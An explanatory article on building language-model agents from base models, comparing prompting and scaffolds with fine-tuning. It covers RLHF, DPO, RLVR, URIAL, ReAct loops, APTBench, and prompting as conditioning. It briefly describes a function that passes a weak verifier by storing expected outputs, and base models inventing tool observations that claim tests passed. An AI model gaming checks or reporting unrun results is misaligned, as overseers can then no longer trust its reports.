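# Turning pretrained language models into agents: prompting and scaffolding compared with fine-tuning

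## What are base models, agents, scaffolds and fine-tuning?

A language model agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions such as running a command or searching the web. The model starts out as a program that predicts text, and developers can turn it into an agent in two ways. They can give it suitable text and run it inside a program that carries out the actions the model writes. Or they can train the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

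### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The chain rule of probability turns these into a probability for a whole text:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The rule holds for any sequence, not only language. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "Paris", the continuation "Paris." has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

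Pretraining adjusts the weights to make real text as probable as possible under this formula. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops at a special end token, or when the text fills the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. Because the draw is random, the same prompt (the text the model starts from) can lead to different answers.

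Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the term base model for a model that has gone through pretraining and no later stage. Base models continue documents, and in a document a question is not always followed by its answer. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with "What is the capital of Germany?", as a list of quiz questions would. Base models can also produce more harmful continuations, because internet text contains insults, private data and falsehoods, and the pretraining objective favours imitating these too (Korbak, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024).

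### From a predictor to an agent

A model on its own produces text and stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that it is not yet an agent because it has no loop to keep it running, no memory from one call to the next and no tools. The program that supplies these is the scaffold, which many engineers now call a harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so any information it carries from one step to the next must be in its context.

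The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are used loosely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats them as near-synonyms, slightly preferring "scaffold" for the bare code and "harness" for the finished product. An evaluation harness is a separate program that runs a complete agent through a set of test tasks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its purpose of giving the model, at every step, all the useful context and nothing misleading. That definition covers most of what scaffolds do, but probably not all. For example, a sandbox can block network access regardless of what the model has read. Gertler and colleagues therefore distinguish instructions, which a model may fail to follow, from permissions, which the surrounding software enforces.

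### Policies, rewards and rollouts

Several terms used to discuss agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. It is often easier to treat a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action and calculate its probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ with the chain rule. A reward is a number that measures how good an action or outcome was.

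A rollout is one complete run on a task. For an agent it includes whatever the environment sends back, such as error messages and web pages, so its probability has factors that do not come from the model:

$$\Pr(\tau) = \mathrm{start}(s_1) \cdot \prod_{k=1}^{n} \big[\, \pi(a_k \mid s_k) \cdot \mathrm{env}(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k) \,\big]$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the rollout, $n$ is the number of steps, $\mathrm{start}(s_1)$ is the probability of the starting situation, and the $\mathrm{env}$ factor is the probability of the environment's response to action $a_k$. Training the model changes only the $\pi$ factors. A scaffold can change the other factors too, since a new tool or a longer time limit alters how the environment responds to an action. When a chatbot gives a single answer, there is no environment response to include, so the mathematics of chat training is simpler.

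KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A base model might follow a question with an answer half of the time and with another question the other half (distribution $Q$). Suppose that after some training it answers nine times out of ten (distribution $P$). With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about $0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different result, about 0.51.

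The measure is also lopsided in a way that matters for training. If the trained model always answered, the divergence from $Q$ would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so dropping a behaviour altogether costs a modest amount. Adding a behaviour to which $Q$ gives probability zero would make the divergence infinite. (Real language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so in practice the cost is large rather than infinite.)

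### What each kind of training takes in and changes

Fine-tuning is any further training that changes a pretrained model's weights. The common methods differ mainly in the kind of feedback they use.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with answers to imitate. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers usually compute it only on the answer's tokens, so that the model gets better at writing answers rather than users' questions. The most visible change is in format. When asked for the capital of France, the model that used to list more quiz questions now replies that it is Paris. Data needs have grown. Lambert's textbook gives about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024.

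Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes in comparisons. A person, or nowadays often another AI model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice; a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Next, the model in training writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The update is less exotic than it sounds. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that its gradient is that of ordinary imitation, with each answer weighted by its reward. The full objective also charges for drift:

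$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that copy. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and without it the policy can end up producing high-scoring answers that read badly. The objective has an exact solution, the frozen model's distribution reweighted by reward, and much of the argument about whether RLHF is a form of conditioning depends on that solution.

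Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons and has the same objective, but needs no separate reward model. Minimising its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again using the frozen copy as the reference. Lambert, who built several open models with DPO, calls it far cheaper and simpler than RLHF and estimates, as a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, that it reaches about 80% or more of the final performance.

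Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and it checks code by running tests. A correct result receives a reward of 1, and any other result receives 0. The model generates several answers to each problem, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct ones more likely. This process is repeated many times on the same problems. If every answer to a problem is wrong, the model has little to learn from, so the method depends on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

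Lambert calls the reward in RLVR exact, in contrast to the learned reward of RLHF, but it is only as accurate as the check used to assign it. His textbook illustrates the method with a function for the Fibonacci numbers, tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that only stored the three correct outputs would also receive full reward. The same method extends to agents, with the check run after the model has completed a whole rollout with tool calls.

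### Two routes to an agent

| | Change the context | Change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is altered | The text the model receives, and the program that assembles it and runs its tools | The numbers inside the model |
| What data it needs | Instructions, perhaps a few worked examples | Thousands to millions of example answers, comparisons or checkable tasks |
| How long it lasts | As long as the text stays in the context | In every later run, until someone trains the model again |
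| Who can do it | Anyone who can send the model text | Anyone with the weights and the hardware, or with access to a developer's fine-tuning service |

Prompts are short-lived, which is inconvenient in practice. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, warns that each session starts with a fresh context and that instructions from early in a long session can get lost when the scaffold condenses the conversation to save space. It recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the scaffold loads at the start of each session. This makes a prompt behave more like a permanent change, though it still takes up room in the context each time.

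The compute needed to change the weights varies widely. A small job may train only a few added matrices and leave the rest of the model unchanged. At the other end, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made RLVR popular in 2025, took 147,000 GPU-hours, according to Lambert's textbook. That was about 5% of the compute used to pretrain the underlying model, and the share has been rising since.

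Deployed agents in 2026 use both scaffolding and fine-tuning, and developers fit the model and the scaffold to each other. Gertler and colleagues note that companies train their models with particular scaffolds in place, and Bolin mentions that Codex ships with separate instruction files for individual models. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a comparison of prompting with training means little unless it holds one of them fixed.

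Results collected by Gertler and colleagues show how much the scaffold alone can matter. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another. The set had only 50 tasks, so the difference is between one task and six, and the two scaffolds may have used different amounts of computation. A controlled comparison on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, gives stronger evidence. With the same model, a package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Training alone can also improve results substantially. Lambert's textbook reports that the developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average across popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by redoing only the training that follows pretraining.

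So both routes work, and three questions follow about how they are related. The first is whether prompting is conditioning in the mathematical sense, which would mean replacing the model's distribution over texts with its distribution given that some event occurs. Marks and colleagues say that a prompt that sets up a dialogue with a helpful assistant does condition the base model "in the sense of probability distributions". But a prompt is a string of tokens, while "the agent reaches its goal" is an event in the world, so it isn't obvious that writing about the event conditions the model on it.

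Another question is whether fine-tuning is also a form of conditioning. Korbak argues that aligning a language model with human preferences can be seen as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the preferences as the evidence. If that is right, prompting and RLHF both condition the pretrained model, at least when the model gives single answers. It is harder to say whether this holds for an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

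The last question is what difference the choice makes in practice. This includes which route gives the more able agent for the money, how the agent behaves in situations not covered by the prompt or the training data, and whether an agent made by prompting is any safer than one made by reinforcement learning.

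## How do a prompt and a scaffold turn a text predictor into an agent?

Base models learn mostly from text written by people with goals, such as reporting a bug, arguing a case or selling a car. To predict such text well, a model has to predict what someone with that goal would write next. A base model can therefore produce goal-directed text even though nobody trained it to pursue a goal. The prompt determines what kind of writer the model imitates, and the scaffold connects the actions in the model's text to real files and programs.

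### The prompt as evidence about the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) sets out this account in detail. It treats a body of text as the work of many people, each with beliefs and desires, who intend to communicate something and write it down. The model is trained only on the finished texts. But a text that opens by arguing that rutabagas are sentient was probably written by someone with other unusual beliefs, so a model will predict the rest better if its internal state reflects what sort of person is writing. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form such a state, partially and approximately, and that it then shapes the text they generate.

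In symbols, with $w$ standing for a kind of writer:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid w, x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The first factor is the weight on each kind of writer given the text so far, and the second is the probability that such a writer would put $x_{t+1}$ next. No part of the network's code lists the writers or carries out the sum. The claim is only that a well-trained network's output comes out roughly as if it did. (Whether real networks weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires is a separate, empirical matter.)

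Suppose the training text contains one bug report by a careful engineer for every 99 by careless ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A prompt contains three lines: the name of a failing test, the exact error message, and the steps that reproduce the error. A careful engineer is ten times as likely as a careless one to write each line, so by Bayes' rule each line multiplies the odds by ten. The probability that the report comes from a careful engineer is about 9% after one line, 50% after two, and 91% after three, when the odds are 1,000 to 99.

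This changes what the model is likely to write next. If careful engineers run the tests before editing 80% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time, the prompt raises the probability of a continuation that begins by running the tests from about 11% to 74%. The three lines shift probability toward a kind of writer already present in the training text, without teaching the model anything new about engineering.

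The multiplication assumes that a careful engineer is still ten times as likely as a careless one to write each line, given the lines before it. Stating three times in a prompt that the writer is an expert doesn't justify three factors of ten, because careful and careless writers alike may well repeat a claim they have already made.

The model's own output also becomes part of the context. If the model instead happens to sample an edit to the file without running the tests, the odds in favour of the careful engineer drop from about 10 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, and the chance that the next step is a careful one drops from 74% to 58%. Andreas notes more generally that no set of beliefs is fixed when sampling starts, and that each sampled token adds some information about the writer to the context.

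*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) puts the same feature in theatrical terms. A dialogue agent resembles a performer in improvised theatre more than an actor with a script, because at any moment many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. On this view the model is a simulator, a general rule for continuing text, and the characters it produces are simulacra. Goals belong to the simulacra. The same weights can continue both sides of a negotiation, and it would be odd to ask which side the network is on. Pretraining also gives the network no reason to steer events, since its predictions never alter the training text that comes next. (Marks, Lindsey and Olah have since extended this way of thinking to fine-tuned models, under the name of persona selection.)

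The cleanest evidence that models track the writer comes from a toy experiment. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents by three kinds of imaginary author: one believed a set of propositions A, one believed a different set B, and one believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on the documents without labelling the authors. When he sampled from it, 31% of the new documents fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only the author who believed everything, which is close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five tokens. When he set the starting state to the average for A documents, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time. This last result matters most because it shows that the state affects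 the output and doesn't merely correlate with it.

For larger models, Andreas cites other people's experiments. In one, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. In another, researchers tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure was 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of these prompts contained facts relevant to the questions, so they changed which of its possible answers the model gave.

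These results support the account in narrow cases, and Andreas claims no more than that. Even when answering as Professor Smith, the model got 42% of the questions wrong. The most humanlike samples in Andreas's paper, including one in which a physicist called Pat correctly predicts how a leaf falls in a vacuum, came from text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained that model further after pretraining, so the samples are weak evidence about base models.

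### Prompts that produce an assistant

A practical way to test the idea is to write the beginning of a document in which an assistant helps people and see whether the model continues it. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They did not adjust the text to any test.

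The researchers then wrote roughly 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty, harm and other behaviour, each a choice between two responses. The prompt improved the models' choices, and more so for larger models. With the prompt, the larger models also did better on the items about harm, even though none of the 14 conversations includes a refusal of a dangerous request. We would expect this on the inferred-author account. Someone who is considerate and accurate through 14 conversations would probably not help build a bomb, and a model that has learned which traits go together in people can infer the trait that the conversations don't show.

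On two programming tests of models with extra training on code, the prompt raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters but lowered those of the smaller models. Askell and colleagues think the long prompt confused the small models. In conversation, however, people who compared responses from the larger models tended to prefer the full prompt to a shorter version with a single example conversation.

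Prompting a model with a text has a different effect from fine-tuning it on the same text. For example, a model with the list of numbers from 1 to 63 in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on that list and then started with an empty context doesn't, because the fine-tuning has only made lists of that sort more probable. If $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is the text to come, prompting gives $p(X \mid C)$, whereas fine-tuning shifts $p(X)$ towards text that resembles $C$.

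Training can still put the effect of a prompt into the weights. Askell and colleagues trained a copy of the model without the prompt to match the predictions the original made with it, a method they called context distillation. This frees the space the prompt took up, and it worked almost as well as the prompt on many of their tests, although people preferred the model with the prompt about 53% of the time.

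Later researchers used much less text. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL. They started from the observation that a base model given only a question may repeat it, add more questions, supply background or answer unhelpfully. URIAL describes a helpful and harmless assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT, each with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. OpenAI's models graded responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. URIAL raised the base version of Llama-2-7B from 2.90 to 4.33, while Meta's own RLHF version scored 4.47. With two stronger base models, URIAL scored slightly higher than the tuned versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B.

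Lin and colleagues compared tuned and base models token by token to explain why so little text was enough. They had a tuned Llama-2 model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked the chosen token at each position. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals, and they clustered near the start of the answer.

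These percentages overstate how alike the two models are when each runs alone, because at every position the base model's context contained the tuned model's answer up to that point. Once an answer has opened by thanking the user for asking, even a base model will usually go on to answer. Also, 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens. These hardly matter in an essay if they are words like "However" and "Thank", but in an agent one of them may begin a tool call or end a turn.

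The near-parity with tuned models has not held up well. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) evaluates URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard test in which the model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Base with URIAL: first answer | Tuned: first answer | Base with URIAL: follow-up | Tuned: follow-up |
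|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Of the nine base models they compared, only Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B beat their tuned versions on the first answer, and Lin and colleagues had used both in the original experiments. None of the nine beat its tuned version on the follow-up. The follow-up gap is more worrying for agents, which may take dozens of turns. Part of the gap arises because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. Giving Llama-3.1-8B examples with two exchanges raised its follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, and the best variant reached 6.71, but the tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more examples did not close the gap either, as scores levelled off after 10 to 30.

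Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from how the program chose tokens. With Lin and colleagues' settings, which always take the most probable token and penalise repetition, a base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first answer with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The written rules in the prompt made no clear difference, and most of the prompt's benefit came from the examples.

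The effects of different kinds of examples fit the inferred-author account, although the test was not designed with it in mind. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 7.81 with six good ones. Moving each answer in those six examples to the next question cut the score to 2.13. Compared with the no-example baseline, showing three questions without their answers lowered the score to 4.48, while showing the answers without the questions raised it to 6.83. On the inferred-author account, a list of bare questions suggests a writer who lists questions, and a page of mismatched answers suggests a writer who doesn't answer what people ask.

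Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning, not just a prompt.

### The scaffold loop, step by step

A prompt alone also can't give a model the ability to carry out actions. Askell and colleagues warn that a prompted model may imitate a capable assistant's manner and imply, for instance, that it can book a flight. The model can book one only if a program reads its text and contacts the airline.

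AI researchers built programs of this kind long before language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) compares language models to production systems, which hold a set of rules for rewriting strings and apply them in turn. A language model also takes a string and extends it, but it gives a probability distribution over many possible results instead of one fixed result. Something outside the rules or the model still has to choose when to apply them and what to do with the output. In a language model agent, the scaffold does this by repeating the following steps.

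1. The scaffold builds the context by joining the instructions, a description of each tool, the task and the record of earlier steps into one text.
2. The model extends this text token by token.
3. The scaffold stops the generation when the model produces an end token or an agreed marker, such as the word that introduces a tool result.
4. The scaffold parses the new text, which means that it looks for the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it.
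5. It runs the tool.
6. It appends the tool's output to the record.
7. It goes back to the first step, unless the model has submitted its work or the run has used up its allowance of time or money.

Suppose the task is to repair a small Python file, stats.py, whose tests fail. The agent has a command line, a file editor and a "submit" tool. A run might go like this:

| Step | Thought (from the model) | Action (from the model) | Observation (from the scaffold) |
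|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test output should show which function is wrong. | Run the tests | The test for an empty list fails. Expected 0, got a division by zero in stats.py, line 2. |
| 2 | Line 2 is probably the average. | Open stats.py | `def mean(xs):` / `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` |
| 3 | An empty list has length zero, so the function needs a special case. | Change line 2 to `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | File saved. |
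| 4 | The change may have broken something else. | Run the tests | 6 tests passed. |
| 5 | Everything passes. | Submit | (The run ends.) |

The pattern of thought, action and observation comes from ReAct, a prompting method from 2022 whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". To the model the whole table is one growing document. If $c_k$ is the context at step $k$, $a_k$ the text that the model writes (thought and action together) and $o_k$ the observation, then

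$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_k), \qquad o_k \sim \mathrm{env}(\cdot \mid c_k, a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus a_k \oplus o_k$$

where $\sim$ means "drawn from" and $\oplus$ means "followed by". This simple form assumes that everything which matters about the state of the files is in the context or follows from it. In step 3 the model can produce the right edit because the error message and the faulty line are both in $c_3$. A chatbot without tools would have had to guess at them.

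The thoughts in the second column change nothing outside the model, but Andreas gives a reason to spend tokens on them. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning can require a search of any length. Writing out intermediate results lets the model spread a long computation over many tokens. However, these notes take up space that could otherwise hold the task or the description of the agent. On the inferred-author account, the thoughts also affect what the model does next, because a writer who has just noted that the change may have broken something is likely to run the tests.

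### Memory, reflection and sub-agents

Most of the more elaborate agent designs change one or two steps of this loop and leave the weights alone.

Memory changes how the scaffold builds the context. In the simple loop, the record grows until it fills the context window. In 2022, when windows held a few thousand tokens, Andreas considered this a basic obstacle, because a person's beliefs and aims don't fit into a few pages. Windows are now much longer, but scaffolds still condense long sessions into summaries, or save notes in a file and load only the relevant ones, so $c_{k+1}$ no longer contains the full record. This can leave out details the agent needs later. For example, if the summary of the run above omitted that the test expects 0, a later edit could change the return value and break the test again.

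Reflection adds a second loop around the first. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent attempts a task and receives feedback on whether it succeeded. If it failed, the scaffold prompts the model to write down what went wrong and places this note in the context of the next attempt. An agent that had submitted the repair without running the tests might start its second attempt with a reminder to run them first. This is something like learning from experience, with the lesson stored as text. How well it works depends on the quality of the feedback. A failed test helps locate the problem, but if the only feedback is the model's own assessment of its work, the note may record a mistaken diagnosis, and the next attempt will then build on it.

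A scaffold can also offer sub-agents as tools. One of the available actions starts another copy of the loop, with its own prompt and an empty record, and the main agent receives that copy's final report as the observation. The main agent can thus have fifty files searched while adding only one paragraph to its own context, but it doesn't see anything the report omits. Sub-agents can also be prompted to write as different characters. If a model wrote an edit when prompted as a hurried programmer, the same model may find fault with that edit when prompted as a strict reviewer, because the second prompt is evidence for a different kind of writer.

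### Where base models break the loop

The loop depends on the model writing one action in the right format and then stopping. Base models are bad at this because they learned to predict text.

The oddest failure is that the model invents the tool's reply. After step 4 of the run above, the most natural continuation of the document is an observation, so a base model will write one. Because programmers tend to show their fixes working, it will probably write that the tests passed, even though no test has run. If the scaffold leaves the invented line in the record, every later step will build on it as if it were real. Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure in chat, where base models added further questions to the one they had received.

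The usual remedy is the stop marker in step 3 of the loop. The scaffold ends generation as soon as the model writes the word "Observation", discards anything after it, and inserts the real result. In the dialogues of Askell and colleagues, the stop marker was the label "Human:", which meant the model had finished its answer and was about to write the user's next question.

A stop marker only works if the model writes it exactly, so it is vulnerable to the second kind of failure, drifting out of format. The model may describe the command in a sentence instead of issuing it, or rename a tool halfway through, and the parser then finds nothing to run. Even rare slips add up over a long run. If 2% of actions are malformed, the chance of getting through 50 steps without one is $0.98^{50}$, about 36%. A scaffold can send back an error message and let the model try again, but each message also makes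 the record look more like the work of someone who gets commands wrong.

Random sampling makes such slips more likely because it sometimes picks an improbable token. Zhao and colleagues found that a base model's answer quality depended heavily on the sampling settings, while the tuned version did about equally well under all of them.

The third problem is that a base model may not stop when it has finished the task. Many documents contain one solved exercise after another, so a model that has submitted its repair may make up a new task and start solving it. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their comparisons by human judges because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop marker. A few worked examples in the prompt reduce all these failures by making the right format more probable, but a wrong token is still possible, and the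 chance that one appears somewhere grows with the length of the run.

### What APTBench measures in base models

Because of these failures, an ordinary agent test poorly measures what a base model knows. The model may score zero because of its formatting even if it can recognise a good plan. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by converting parts of finished agent runs into questions that a text predictor can answer.

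The benchmark uses successful runs by people or agents. The model sees the task and the first $T$ steps, and is tested on step $T+1$. Some questions ask it to choose among several plans. Others ask it to write the next command, which must match the original exactly. Some of the wrong plans are copies of the right one with steps missing, added or out of order, and others come from a later point in the same run. Further questions test single skills, such as locating a bug, choosing a patch that fixes it, or telling which statements in a report a web page supports. There are 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on deep research, meaning long web searches that end in an answer or a report. Most prompts include three worked examples.

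| Base model | Parameters | Software engineering | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 24.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | 49.9 | 61.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 41.9 | 51.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 34.9 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 50.0 | 66.4 |
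| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 52.6 | 53.1 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model must exceed some minimum size, since the smallest Qwen3 model is far behind the other three, which are close together. But the gap varies by skill. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised the score for choosing a plan to set up a program's environment from 35% to 72%, and the score for handling set-up errors from 17% to 62%. It barely changed the scores for choosing patches and tests. So any threshold seems to apply to some skills and not to agent ability as a whole.

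Above that size, scores aren't closely related to the number of parameters. Seed-OSS-36B does about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 on software engineering and better than Kimi K2 on deep research. Models of similar size can also score very differently, such as Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, or GLM-4.5-Air and Llama 4 Scout. Qin and colleagues attribute this to whether the developers included material suited to agents in the pretraining data. That is plausible and would fit the inferred-author account, since a model trained on many agent runs has already learned a character it can continue. But the models come from different companies and differ in many ways, and nobody trained the same model with and without such data for this comparison.

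If the explanation is right, it also makes the term "base model" less precise. A base model from 2025 may have been trained on thousands of runs in which an agent plans, acts and receives feedback, while the models in the URIAL experiments mostly had not been. A loop prompt that failed on a base model in 2023 might well work unchanged on a newer one.

All the models remained weak at some skills, such as locating a bug. That question offers the faulty piece of code and three others from the same file, so guessing would score 25%, and the best models scored 34%. Scores varied much more on choosing a correct patch. The small models scored between 25% and 30%, DeepSeek-V3 scored 50%, and Kimi K2 scored 66%. The large GLM-4.5 model scored zero on writing the next command in a bug-fixing run. This looks like a formatting problem, because the smaller version scored 27% on the same task and the large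 model scored 43% on commands for setting up an environment.

A base model's APTBench score seems to give some indication of how well agents later made from it perform. Across the models with public base versions, APTBench scores correlated with the tuned versions' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, much more closely than scores on general tests did. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were up to 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. But there are few models, and companies tune them differently, so the correlation can't show how much of an agent's ability was present before tuning.

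A base model also never acts on its own output in APTBench. Each question that continues a run starts from the earlier steps of a successful attempt, and on the inferred-author account, those steps are strong evidence that the writer is competent. In a real run, the model has to produce the earlier steps itself, and its first bad step becomes part of the context for the next one.

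## Is prompting conditioning in the mathematical sense?

Saying that a prompt conditions a language model can mean three things. The first is that the prompt conditions the model's own distribution over text on the opening tokens, which follows from the chain rule alone. The second is that the model responds to evidence in the prompt as a Bayesian learner would, which experiments support only roughly and in simple cases. The third is that the model is conditioned on the fact the prompt states, which is generally false.

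### Fixing the opening tokens

Conditioning a distribution on an event means dropping every outcome in which the event does not happen and scaling up the rest until they add up to 1. For a distribution $P$ over texts and a condition $c$ that a text may or may not satisfy,

$$P(x \mid c) = \begin{cases} P(x)/P(c) & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $P(c)$ is the total probability of all the texts that satisfy $c$. Suppose four texts have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last two satisfy $c$. Then $P(c)$ is 0.3, and those two texts now have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. One is still twice as likely as the other, because conditioning never changes the relative odds of the outcomes that remain.

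With a prompt, the condition is that the text begins with certain tokens. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) gives the formal link. Let $\vec{p}(u)$ be the total probability of all texts that begin with the string $u$. The model's probability for a next token $v$ is then a ratio:

$$p(v \mid u) = \frac{\vec{p}(uv)}{\vec{p}(u)}$$

The network outputs this ratio directly, so we don't have to add up the probabilities of the texts. When we multiply the ratios along a continuation, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the probability of the whole text divided by the total probability of texts that start with the prompt, which is by definition the conditional probability of the continuation given the prompt.

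This argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A network with random weights also conditions its output on the prompt, and that output is gibberish. So Marks and colleagues are right that a prompt conditions the base model, but this alone gives no reason to expect a sensible response.

The argument assumes that the program samples at temperature 1, using the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature raises each next-token probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results, which favours tokens that were already likely. Other common settings drop the least likely tokens. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, a program that always takes the most probable token will answer "yes" every time. This changes the relative odds of the continuations, so the program no longer samples from the conditional distribution.

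The argument also assumes that the model writes from left to right, but some newer models can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports the probability that one such model, LLaDA-2.1-mini, gives to a fixed text when it fills in the tokens in different orders. Under a single coherent distribution, every order would give the same probability. The log probabilities differed by about 0.5 natural-log units per token, so the probabilities of a 20-token sentence would differ by a factor of about 22,000. The model's conditional probabilities therefore don't all belong to one distribution that a prompt could condition.

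A left-to-right model avoids this inconsistency because it predicts tokens in only one order. However, it can efficiently condition only on the beginning of a text. Requiring a story to end with "happily ever after" also fixes a few tokens, but the model has no direct way to sample the text that comes before them.

### Does the model update like a Bayesian learner?

On the inferred-author account, a language model behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are about the writer. This is hard to check with ordinary text because nobody knows the right probabilities, so researchers have mostly tested it on coin flips and similar data.

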